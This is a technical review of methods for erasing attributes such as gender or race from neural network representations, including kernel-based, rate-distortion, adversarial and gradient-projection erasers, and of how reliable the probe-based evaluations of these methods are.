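The theorem also depends on Simai and colleagues' assumption that X = f(U, Z), where U is everything worth keeping, U is independent of Z, and f never maps two different pairs to the same vector. They acknowledge that this is idealised. If U contains information about Z, no code can keep all of U and be independent of Z.

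The assumption can also hold for an undesirable U. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, all of them nurses or surgeons. 90% of the women are nurses, and 90% of the men are surgeons. Each vector records only profession and gender. Let the code be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and 0 for everyone else. The code is 1 for 90% of each gender, so it is independent of gender, and the code and gender together determine profession. Both conditions of the theorem therefore hold exactly. But half the people with code 1 are nurses, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the code alone reveals nothing about profession. Decoding a female nurse's code with the label "man" produces a surgeon. The theorem guarantees that the code is as informative as possible about X as a whole, but not about any particular part of X.

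### Why the theorem does not cover trained codes

Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to codes that meet the conditions and don't show that training produces such codes. Training minimises a weighted sum, so it can leave some dependence on Z if that improves reconstruction. It also uses samples and approximate kernel features, and gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a poor solution. Most of the permutation tests on tweets rejected independence with 5,000 examples, which suggests that training does fall short of the conditions in practice.

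For imperfect reconstruction there is a partial guarantee. If U can be recovered stably from X and Z, meaning that a small error in X causes at most L times as large an error in U, then

average squared error in U ≤ L² × average squared error in X.

This bound covers only how well U is preserved, and it holds whether or not the code is independent of Z. The paper does not bound how well a predictor can recover Z when HSIC is small but not zero, as it is after real training.

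Simai and colleagues simulated what happens when the assumption about U fails. They generated a three-part U and made Z, a variable with four categories, depend on the first part to varying degrees. After erasure, neural-network probes predicted Z with accuracy near the chance level of 25%, however strong the dependence. The two unrelated parts of U remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first part became harder to recover as its link with Z grew stronger. In this case the method removed only the information that conflicted with independence, but the simulation used 16-dimensional vectors and a known structure, which makes the problem much easier than with real embeddings.

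### FaRM and KRaM: counting bits

Two earlier methods use neither MMD nor HSIC. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced FaRM, which trains a neural network using the rate-distortion function. This function estimates how many bits per vector are needed to store a set of vectors with an error of at most about ε. For n vectors with d coordinates, stacked as the rows of a matrix V, it is

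R(V) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) VᵀV).

The more directions the vectors fill, the more bits they need. For example, for vectors of length 1 in a plane, with ε² = 0.1, R is 2.20 bits if they all lie along one line and 3.46 bits if they are spread evenly in all directions.

Without task labels, FaRM maximises R(V | Z) + R(V), where R(V | Z) is the weighted average of the rates within the groups. The first term pushes members of the same group apart, so they no longer form a recognisable cluster, and the second encourages the whole set to remain varied. FaRM normalises all vectors to the same length, because otherwise the network could raise both rates by making them longer.

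When task labels are available, FaRM trains a classifier while also maximising R(V | Z) − R(V). Maximising this difference spreads each group out while keeping the whole set of vectors compact, so the groups have to overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that this doesn't work without a task, because the vectors then collapse into a small region and lose most of their information.

KRaM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extends the idea to continuous variables. It multiplies each inner product between two vectors by the similarity of their values of Z:

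R(V | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²)(VVᵀ ⊙ K)).

Here K contains the similarities and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For categories, an entry of K is 1 if the two examples have the same label and 0 otherwise. For age, K could be a Gaussian kernel, so KRaM would push apart the representations of two people aged 40 and 41 more strongly than those of two people aged 20 and 70.

Maximising R(V | K) alone can expand the whole set, leaving the groups larger but still separate. Making the set as small as possible would destroy other information. KRaM therefore maximises R(V | K) − λ|R(V) − b|, where b is the rate of the original vectors. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the first term as driving erasure and the second as preserving the overall rate.

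An optimal value of FaRM's objective without task labels, or of KRaM's objective, doesn't imply independence, at least when Z is categorical, whereas an HSIC of zero does. Suppose we reverse the sign of every vector in one group. The inner products within each group stay the same, and so does VᵀV, because (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. Both objectives therefore keep the same value. But if two groups had the same distribution, reversing one makes them differ, unless that distribution is symmetric around zero. Even a linear classifier may then be able to tell the groups apart. The objective alone therefore can't guarantee that Z is hidden from a probe, and if FaRM or KRaM hides it, this is partly due to the solutions that training tends to find.

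### Could someone undo the erasure?

Saillenfest and Lemberger also object that FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions, which at best become nearly non-invertible during training. If e is invertible, anyone who knows it can recover X from V and then predict Z as well as before. Someone who doesn't know e could in principle train a sufficiently flexible probe to do the same. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe the erasure function as a "bijective mapping", or one-to-one map.

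The main numerical evidence is the rank of the output, the number of linearly independent directions it spans. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on biographies, FaRM's output had rank 759 out of 768 and KRaM's had rank 593. On word vectors, the ranks were 295 and 289 out of 300, respectively. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had presented a high rank as a strength because it suggested that FaRM preserved more information than INLP.

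Rank doesn't determine whether a non-linear map loses information. Dividing every vector by its length leaves the rank unchanged but loses the original lengths. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, this map removes all information about Z. Conversely, a map can in theory combine several numbers into one by interleaving their digits, which gives a rank of 1 but loses no information. Neural networks with ReLUs are also not necessarily invertible, since a ReLU turns every negative number into zero.

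Removal depends on whether the groups defined by Z have the same distribution after erasure. A non-invertible map doesn't guarantee this. LEACE, for example, discards a direction but often leaves Z easy to predict. The same criterion applies to Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder, whose encoders are neural networks. If X reveals Z, an HSIC of exactly zero between the erased representation and Z rules out an invertible map, but a small estimate doesn't.

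Akbari and colleagues show how such a failure can look like success. They trained a single encoder with four hidden layers using their HSIC loss, without the realignment step. Neural-network probes then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After the eigenvalue step reduced the dimension of the vectors, new neural-network probes also reached about that level. The encoder had mixed the two groups finely enough to make the first probes hard to train, but it hadn't made the groups' distributions match.

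### What each method requires

| Method | Task labels | Continuous Z | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | Not used | No, Z must have categories | Unchanged, but the vectors fill only r dimensions |
| Obliviator | Optional | Possible with a kernel for Z, but the tests used categories | Shrinks over the iterations |
| Conditional autoencoder | Not used | HSIC allows it, but the method and theorem assume categories | 512 numbers in the tests |
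| FaRM | Optional | No, Z must have categories | Can stay the same |
| KRaM | Not used | Yes, and Z can also be a vector | Can stay the same |

Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest both FaRM and KRaM for continuous variables, but FaRM's formula needs the examples to belong to categories. Age, for instance, would have to be divided into bands, and information about age differences within each band could remain.

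The length of the output matters if the vectors have to go back into a network. A later layer that takes 768 numbers can accept LEOPARD's output directly, but not a 512-number code. The conditional autoencoder can restore the original length by decoding every code with the same value of Z, for example "man" for all biographies. The decoded vector then depends only on the code, so it can't contain more information about gender than the code does. But decoding also introduces reconstruction errors into the network. When Simai and colleagues replaced a language model's final activations with decoded ones at every step, the model no longer produced usable text, even when they left the variable unchanged.

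## How do methods that work against a trained classifier work?

Instead of measuring dependence with a kernel, an eraser can train a probe to predict Z and then change the vectors so that the probe fails. Methods of this kind repeat a loop:

1. Train a probe, usually a small neural network, to predict Z from the current vectors.
2. Change the vectors so that this probe no longer works.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until new probes score close to the floor.

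INLP runs this loop with linear classifiers. The non-linear methods differ mainly in the second step. Adversarial training changes the network that produces the vectors, whereas IGBP and MANCE keep the network fixed and change the vectors directly. None of these methods guarantees non-linear guardedness, because a probe can fail to predict Z from vectors that still contain information about it.

### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

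Adversarial training uses three networks. An encoder h turns an input into a vector, a task classifier c predicts the task label y from that vector, and an adversary a predicts Z from the same vector. The encoder should help the classifier and hinder the adversary, which gives a minimax objective:

min over h and c, max over a, of the average of L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z).

L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the weight of removal relative to the task. R-LACE uses a linear version of this game, with a projection in place of the encoder.

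The encoder and the adversary push the same loss in opposite directions, so ordinary training, which lowers one loss for every network, doesn't apply directly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this with a gradient-reversal layer between the two networks. The layer leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. A single training run can therefore adjust the adversary's weights to lower its loss and the encoder's weights to raise it. The paper calls the layer a "pseudo-function" because no real function behaves this way, since a map that leaves its input unchanged has a derivative of 1.

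### The 2018 experiment

The adversary's accuracy usually falls to chance during training. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether this means the variable has been removed. They trained a one-layer recurrent network to encode tweets and predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The variables to remove were race (with dialect as a proxy), gender, and age (under 35 or not). Each experiment had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

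After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same training tweets. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy on the test tweets was 49.0% and the new probe's was 56.0%. The table shows accuracies in per cent for all four experiments, and the adversary finished at around 50% in each.

| Task and removed variable | New probe, encoder trained without adversary | New probe, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
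|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage about race in the sentiment experiment, but very little of the leakage about gender. New probes still reached 58% to 64% accuracy on the tweets used to train the encoder. They should have failed on those tweets if the remaining leakage came from overfitting, so overfitting doesn't explain it.

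A small calculation shows how an adversary can score 50% on average while the vectors reveal Z. Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the encoder output v = bz plus noise, and let the adversary's score be wv. When w and b are small, the adversary's logistic loss is approximately

ln 2 − wb/2.

The adversary lowers this loss by changing w at a rate of b/2, and the encoder raises it by changing b at a rate of −w/2. Together, these updates move w and b in a circle around w = b = 0. The adversary learns the sign of b, the encoder then reverses b, and the adversary has to learn the new sign. The adversary's accuracy is above 50% for half of each cycle and below 50% by the same amount for the other half, so it averages 50%. But a new probe would beat chance except at the two moments in each cycle when b passes through zero. The terms left out of the approximation can damp this motion. Nobody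 has shown that the motion caused the 2018 result, although the adversary's accuracy there fluctuated around 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Giving it hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, compared with 300 in the new probe, didn't help in the sentiment experiment. Raising λ to 5 stopped the network from learning sentiment. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's score from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the task. Restarting the adversary at intervals didn't help.

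### What followed

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) challenged part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the gender and age experiments, testing the probes on tweets by people who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, the probes scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, most scores were close to 50%, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample, which contained tweets from only 436 people.

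This result weakens the claim that the encoders had learned something general about gender or age. It gives less support to the claim that the vectors are safe to release. A probe's failure on blogs shows only that the pattern it learned doesn't carry over, and a new probe trained on blogs might find a different one. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, which had leaked the most in one of the two original experiments.

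Later work supports the more general warning against trusting the adversary. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training on synthetic data with 100 random seeds and found that it was unstable and rarely hid the attribute. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) trained an ensemble of adversaries to learn different internal features, which reduced bias more than a plain ensemble did and made training more stable. Training new classifiers on the frozen vectors also became a common check. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, tried both linear and non-linear classifiers, during training and afterwards.

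The problem persists in recent models. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the unwanted attributes during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. The paper suggests that the adversary may have too little capacity, or that an attribute may correlate with what the model is supposed to predict.

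### Why the next probe can succeed

Suppose a probe outputs a probability for each value of Z, and measure its average cross-entropy loss on the erased vectors V. Even the best possible probe can't get this loss below H(Z | V), the uncertainty about Z that remains once V is known. It follows that

H(Z) − loss ≤ H(Z) − H(Z | V) = I(V; Z).

A probe can therefore prove only a lower bound on how much information V contains about Z. If the probe fails, that bound is zero, which holds for any vectors and so doesn't show that the information is absent.

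Winning the minimax game outright would give a stronger guarantee, but only against the adversary's model family. Even if no network with 300 hidden units can predict Z, a larger network or a kernel classifier may still do so. The representation is guaranteed to be independent of Z only if the adversary can be any function.

Raising a probe's loss too far can also leave Z recoverable. Suppose a probe predicts gender from the sign of a single number, and an eraser multiplies every number by −1. The probe is now wrong every time it used to be right, but a new probe can still predict gender by learning the opposite rule. For the same reason, as Akbari and colleagues note, shuffling points between the groups isn't enough to erase Z.

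### IGBP: moving each vector to the boundary

A better target than a wrong answer is an undecided one. Iterative gradient-based projection, or IGBP, by Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, moves each vector to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe gives both groups a probability of 50%. Let f(x) be the probe's score, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that f is zero on the boundary. The update is

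x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the formula moves x just far enough along it to bring the score to zero if f is linear. With a linear probe, the update is the same as INLP's projection. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the space, so the update also brings the score exactly to zero if x stays within its region.

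The formula comes from minimising ½f(x)² instead of maximising the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probe assigns more probability to the right answer. At 99% probability it is 0.01 times ∇f(x), so the vectors from which gender is easiest to predict would hardly move. The gradient of ½f(x)² there is 4.6 times ∇f(x). This gradient also doesn't depend on the true label, so users can apply IGBP to new vectors without knowing Z.

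One update is usually not enough. Take the feature with standard deviation 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The best possible probe has the score f(x) = (4/9)x² − ln 3, with boundaries at ±1.57, and the update becomes approximately

x′ = x/2 + 1.24/x.

The update moves 3 to 1.91 and 1 to 1.74, both closer to the boundary. But it moves 0.1 to 12.4, because the score is almost flat near zero and the formula divides by its slope. Very large values now come mostly from the narrower group. A new probe that guesses this group whenever |x′| exceeds 3.3 is right about 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the best probe before the update.

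IGBP therefore trains a new probe and repeats the process. Iskander and colleagues stop when a new probe's accuracy is within two percentage points of what always guessing the largest class would achieve, or when accuracy on the main task falls below 98% of its original value. For a continuous variable such as age, they suggest training a regression instead and moving every vector to a point where the regression predicts zero. If age is centred, zero is the mean age, so the prediction carries no information.

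### MANCE: small steps among natural vectors

IGBP can move a vector to a point that no natural input would produce. Avitan and colleagues introduced MANCE in July 2026 to avoid this. The method assumes that the vectors a network produces from natural inputs lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Close to any point on it, the surface is almost flat, and the directions along it are called tangent directions. MANCE estimates these directions and moves vectors only along them.

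In each round, MANCE does the following for every vector x:

1. **Estimate the tangent directions.** Find the k nearest neighbours of x among the original, unedited training vectors. Subtract the neighbours' mean, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how widely the neighbours spread along them, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on that measure the spread. Keep the first r directions.
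2. **Project the gradient.** Scale the probe's gradient at x to length one and call it u. Keep only its part along the r directions, with more weight on directions of wide spread: d = σ₁(v₁·u)v₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·u)vᵣ. Scale d to length one and call it û.
3. **Take a capped step.** Move x to x′ = x − s(û·x)û, where s is the smaller of 64 and 0.1R/|û·x|, and R is the average distance from x to its neighbours.

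The cap limits each move to a tenth of R because the flat approximation holds only close to x. Avitan and colleagues run 60 rounds and train a new probe from scratch every eight rounds, eight probes in total. A single probe would miss information that becomes detectable after the first edits, while training one every round would take longer. They set r to an estimate of the manifold's dimension, with a minimum of 8. The strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch before the first round.

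### One step in two dimensions

Let x = (3, 1), with four neighbours at (1, 1), (5, 1), (3, 0.5) and (3, 1.5). Their mean is (3, 1), and the singular values are 2.83 along the horizontal axis and 0.71 along the vertical axis. With r = 1, the only tangent direction is (1, 0). The average distance R is (2 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1.25, so the largest allowed move is 0.125.

Suppose the probe's score is f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1.6, so the point x = (3, 1) has a score of 1. The gradient is (0.6, 0.8). IGBP subtracts the whole gradient, which moves x to (2.4, 0.2) and brings the score to zero. However, the new second coordinate, 0.2, is lower than that of any of the neighbours, which are all at least 0.5.

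MANCE keeps only the horizontal part of the gradient, so û = (1, 0) and û·x = 3. The step size is s = 0.125/3 ≈ 0.042, and the new vector is (2.875, 1), with a score of 0.925. After about 13 steps of this size, the score reaches zero near (1.33, 1), which lies between natural vectors. The total distance is 1.67, compared with 1 for IGBP, which follows the gradient and so takes the shortest route to the boundary. If MANCE kept both directions, the weights would turn û from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.95, 0.32), which is still mostly horizontal.

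In the example, the formula in the third step removes part of x's component along û. Setting s to 1 would remove the component exactly, but s averaged about 29 in Avitan and colleagues' tests on language models, and a value of 29 reverses the component and makes it 28 times as large. Most steps are therefore better understood as short moves of a fixed length rather than as removals of the component. Their direction depends on the sign of û·x, which measures position relative to the origin, not to the probe's boundary. If the boundary in the example lay to the right of x, the same step would move x away from it and make the probe more certain.

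### Does it matter whether edits stay on the manifold?

Avitan and colleagues' Manifold Constraint Hypothesis is that, among edits with the same effect on Z, those along the manifold preserve other information better than those that leave it. To test this, they built AmbCE++, which keeps the preprocessing and repeated probes of MANCE++ but follows the full gradient, with s fixed at 29.31, the average from MANCE++. AmbCE++ left more leakage than MANCE++ and more often damaged other attributes.

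This comparison doesn't isolate the tangent constraint, because it also changes the rule for step size. Suppose 0.1R is 1 for two vectors whose values of û·x are 0.02 and 0.1. MANCE uses s = 50 and s = 10, so it moves each vector by 1. With the average, s = 30, the same formula would move the first vector by 0.6 and the second by 3. These occasional long moves could cause the damage, rather than leaving the manifold. A cleaner test would drop the projection but keep the cap on each vector's step.

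The hypothesis should matter less when natural vectors fill most of the space, because nearly every direction is then tangent to the manifold. The manifold is also harder to estimate where natural vectors are sparse or the surface curves sharply. Avitan and colleagues estimate a dimension of 34 to 53 for vectors from a dataset on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but 365 to 461 for the biographies. Since k neighbours span at most k − 1 directions, estimating the tangent directions of a 400-dimensional manifold takes more than 400 neighbours. That is over one in 18 of the 7,200 training vectors, so the neighbourhood is hardly local.

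MANCE's largest gains were nevertheless on gender in the biographies, where the hypothesis predicts a smaller advantage. This doesn't clearly refute the hypothesis, because LEACE and CovMatch had already removed almost everything about sycophancy, leaving MANCE little to improve. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) also gives evidence against the premise, rejecting the manifold hypothesis for some tokens in several language models. It tested the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, whereas MANCE edits activations from deeper in the network, so the result doesn't apply to MANCE directly.

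Restricting steps to the manifold's tangent directions can also prevent erasure. Suppose one group's vectors lie on a small sphere and the other's on a larger sphere with the same centre. The two groups have the same mean, so LEACE changes nothing. The probe's gradient points towards or away from the centre, perpendicular to every tangent direction. Small tangent steps move each vector around its own sphere without bringing the groups together, so an eraser has to leave the manifold to remove Z.

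### Cost and new examples

Avitan and colleagues timed several erasers on the same task, removing gender from one language model's vectors with one modern GPU.

| Method | Time to fit and apply | What each new vector needs |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.7 seconds | One affine map |
| IGBP | 20.3 seconds | A score and a gradient from every stored probe, in order |
| Obliviator | 23.6 seconds | Every stored encoder and realignment step, in order |
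| INLP | 286.9 seconds | One projection |
| MANCE++ | 474.9 seconds | Preprocessing, then a neighbour search, a decomposition and a probe gradient in each round |

Singular value decompositions take up about half of MANCE's running time, and Avitan and colleagues expect that a better implementation would be several times faster. Larger datasets take longer. Iskander and colleagues needed one to three hours to run IGBP on 255,000 biographies with an older GPU.

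Adversarial training adds no computation for a new example, because the trained encoder produces the erased vector directly. But it requires training the encoder, so it can't clean vectors that someone else has already computed. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder can clean those vectors, and needs only one pass through a small network for each new one.

In an appendix, Avitan and colleagues say that MANCE's computation is done once and doesn't affect inference, but they list as a limitation that new inputs require a search among the natural vectors. The first claim holds only when the set of vectors to erase is fixed. For new inputs, whoever runs MANCE has to keep the unedited training vectors, which still contain information about Z. This is a drawback if the purpose of the erasure is privacy.

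## How well do the methods perform, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Erasers that aim at full independence have no guarantee on real data, so the evidence for them is experimental. Each recent method performs best in the paper that introduces it. These results are hard to combine because the papers use different probes, limits on damage and rules for choosing which run to report, and in some cases the probe itself failed.

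### Leakage under a limit on damage

Avitan and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 119 settings. The 39 language settings combine 13 models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three variables: gender in the biographies, sycophancy, and whether a response is safe. The vectors come from the middle layer of each model, with 7,200 examples for training and 2,400 for testing. The 80 image settings cover the 40 attributes in CelebA, each with two sets of controls.

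An eraser can always lower leakage by destroying more, so Avitan and colleagues fixed how much damage each one could do. They chose a control for every variable, such as profession for gender, and measured how far erasure lowered a new classifier's accuracy on it. For methods that work in rounds, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, the language results were:

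| Method | Average leakage, in points | Settings within the limit, of 39 | Settings at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

A setting counts as "at the floor" if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of it.

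LEACE left sycophancy 13.3 points above the floor, gender 20.4 and safety 22.2. Adding CovMatch, which deletes two more directions, reduced these to 0.3, 14.8 and 11.5. On these figures, a linear map that also reduces the difference in spread is enough for sycophancy but not for gender. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ brought gender to the floor in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none.

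The image results are less one-sided. When the controls were the attributes least correlated with the target, MANCE++ brought 39 of 40 attributes to the floor within the 3-point limit, compared with 29 for Obliviator and 26 for INLP. With the most correlated controls, MANCE++ managed 28, Obliviator 15 and INLP 26. With a 1-point limit, INLP brought 26 attributes to the floor and MANCE++ only 15, because MANCE++ stayed within the limit on only 19. Each test used only 300 images, so chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about 3 points in either direction.

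### How the cost builds up

Akbari and colleagues plot task accuracy against leakage after every round of Obliviator. Without using task labels, Obliviator reduced leakage from BERT vectors to the floor on all three datasets. The best competing method stopped 8 points above the floor for gender in the biographies, 9 points above for race in the sentiment version of DIAL, and 12 points above for race in the mention version. Fine-tuning BERT for the task and giving the erasers the task labels widened the first two gaps to 14 and 13 points and left the third unchanged.

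Akbari and colleagues also tried vectors from other language models. GPT-2's vectors gave much the same curve as BERT's. Vectors from LLaMA and DeepSeek kept more information about profession at the same level of gender leakage. With task labels, DeepSeek's vectors lost only a little of that information as gender leakage approached the floor. They conclude that more capable models keep gender and profession more separate.

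Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, since BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and DeepSeek's have 4,096. Avitan and colleagues also found the opposite trend in the Qwen2.5 family, where erasure was less complete in larger models. With the 3-point limit, Obliviator left gender 6.6 points above the floor in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points with 1.5 billion and 14.3 points with 3 billion. Wider vectors and a small training set could explain this, so neither result settles whether information is easier to erase from stronger models.

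The sample used for erasure matters too. Akbari and colleagues varied how often each dialect occurred among happy and sad tweets. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They then erased race until a probe's accuracy in predicting it fell to 55%.

| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
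|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to biased estimates of HSIC in skewed samples. Biased estimates can't explain all of the loss, because race predicts sentiment in such a sample, so even an eraser with perfect estimates would lose some accuracy.

### Every new method wins its own comparison

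Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with their own versions of FaRM and KRaM. The LEOPARD rows below include the LEACE stage.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy (floor 53.5%) | Profession accuracy | Race accuracy (floor 50%) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
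| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | – | – | 57.2% | 70.2% |

LEOPARD did better on the biographies and worse on the tweets, where Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a projection has to discard too many dimensions. It also did well on GloVe. With 125 dimensions left, a probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 51.8% accuracy, and the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The correlation was lower with FaRM (0.57) and KRaM (0.58).

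Simai and colleagues report a larger advantage for their conditional autoencoder. On BERT vectors of the biographies, it kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%, against a floor of 53.7%. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% without task labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder also led on three other models, although the LLaMA comparison is at a gender accuracy of 63%, well above the floor. On tweets, the autoencoder matched Obliviator with task labels on mention detection and beat it at low leakage on sentiment.

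Methods that perform very differently in one paper can score nearly the same in another. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* scores erasers by worst-group accuracy, the task accuracy for the group on which the classifier does worst. It requires only that leakage to a linear probe stay below 10%, so an eraser gets no credit for removing information that a linear probe would miss. On biographies, LEACE and LEOPARD both score 59.5% and Obliviator scores 58.2%, while the paper's own eraser reaches 86.5%.

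The papers' main tests differ in several ways at once:

| Source | Probe for the removed variable | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Avitan and colleagues | One network with 128 hidden units | Best round within the damage limit |
| Akbari and colleagues | Highest of three networks and seven support vector machines | Lowest curve from several runs |
| Simai and colleagues | Highest of three runs of a five-layer network | Best of five trained erasers |
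| Saillenfest and Lemberger | Networks from the scikit-learn library | Average of five runs |
| *Operational Abstractions* | Linear | Average of ten runs under a leakage limit |

These differences explain much of the disagreement about particular methods. On BERT vectors of the biographies, KRaM left gender 2.9 points above the floor in Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, but at least 8 points above it in Akbari and colleagues' tests. Taking the highest of ten probes gives a higher score than averaging similar networks, and Saillenfest and Lemberger also used their own rewritten version of KRaM.

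Obliviator's scores seem to conflict even more. Its developers report that it removes gender completely, whereas Avitan and colleagues found that it never reached the floor for gender within a 5-point limit on lost accuracy. These findings can both be true, because in the tests by Simai and colleagues, Obliviator got close to the floor only when profession accuracy had fallen from near 80% to about 56%, a much larger drop than the limit allows. Avitan and colleagues also used middle-layer vectors and far fewer biographies.

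Simai and colleagues report the best of five erasers for every method, which makes each method look better than it would on a typical run. The advantage is largest for methods whose results vary most from run to run. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

### A failed probe is evidence about that probe

A probe can score at the floor because the information is gone, or because the probe is too small, trained too briefly or badly suited to the scale of the vectors, and the score alone doesn't show which. The test probe that Avitan and colleagues use has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe inside MANCE has 512 and trains for 800. The test probe is therefore weaker than the one the eraser has already trained against.

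The reported results show that the test probe sometimes failed. After LEACE, it predicted gender from the vectors of Gemma-3-12B with 53.9% accuracy, exactly the floor. CovMatch then deleted two more directions, and a new probe reached 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the earlier probe must have missed information that LEACE left behind.

A similar comparison undermines the sycophancy result. For Mistral-7B, the probe scored 92.0% after LEACE and 55.1%, the floor, after LEACE and CovMatch. AmbCE++, the variant of MANCE++ that drops the tangent constraint, starts from the output of LEACE and CovMatch and edits it further without using the test labels. After those edits, a new probe scored about 92%. If both runs used the same preprocessing, as the paper describes, CovMatch had left the information about sycophancy in this model's representations and only made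 it harder for a small, briefly trained network to find.

Another warning sign is that, after CovMatch, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy equals the floor to the nearest tenth of a point for 12 of the 13 models. A probe that had learned a useless pattern would usually score slightly below the floor, because it would sometimes guess the smaller class. A match this close suggests that the probe gave the same answer for every example. That's the right behaviour if the vectors contain nothing about sycophancy, but an untrained network may do the same.

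Simai and colleagues show more clearly that probes can understate how much information remains, because they tested an invertible map, which preserves all the information in a vector. They used MiMiC to steer a language model's activations away from toxicity, and new probes then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. When they applied the inverse of MiMiC's map and retrained the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so the first score understated the recoverable accuracy by at least 13.6 points.

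In principle, a probe can fail to detect any information about Z even when the representation fully determines Z. If the earlier example had thirty random signs instead of two, with Z as their product, any twenty-nine of them would carry no information about Z. A large enough network could represent the product, but ordinary gradient training would almost certainly fail to find it, because no partial solution does better than guessing.

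Using several kinds of probe reduces this risk. In the case described earlier, neural networks scored at chance but a support vector machine scored about 80%, and Akbari and colleagues caught the leak only because they had tried both. They also tested a deeper network and random forests, which recovered less than their standard set of ten probes. Simai and colleagues use only neural networks for their main results, which is a weakness given the leak that neural networks missed, although an appendix adds other probes.

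### Averages that leave out the hard cases

Avitan and colleagues average leakage only over the settings in which an eraser stays within the limit. An eraser that exceeds the limit in the hardest settings can therefore get a better average than one that stays within it.

The effect can be large, as with LEACE followed by CovMatch. This method makes a single edit, so its leakage on a given photograph attribute is the same under every limit. But with the most correlated controls, its average leakage rises from 0.5 points under the 1-point limit to 5.1 points under the 10-point limit, because the average then covers 40 attributes instead of 12. Obliviator's average of 0.0 under the 1-point limit covers only two attributes.

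Avitan and colleagues report this coverage alongside each average and warn readers to consider the two together. But two of their tables give different averages for Obliviator. In the main table, it stays within the 3-point limit in all 39 language settings, with an average leakage of 4.0 points. Another table gives an average of 0.0 over 13 settings. Obliviator reached the floor in 13 settings, so the second table probably leaves out all the settings where it failed to.

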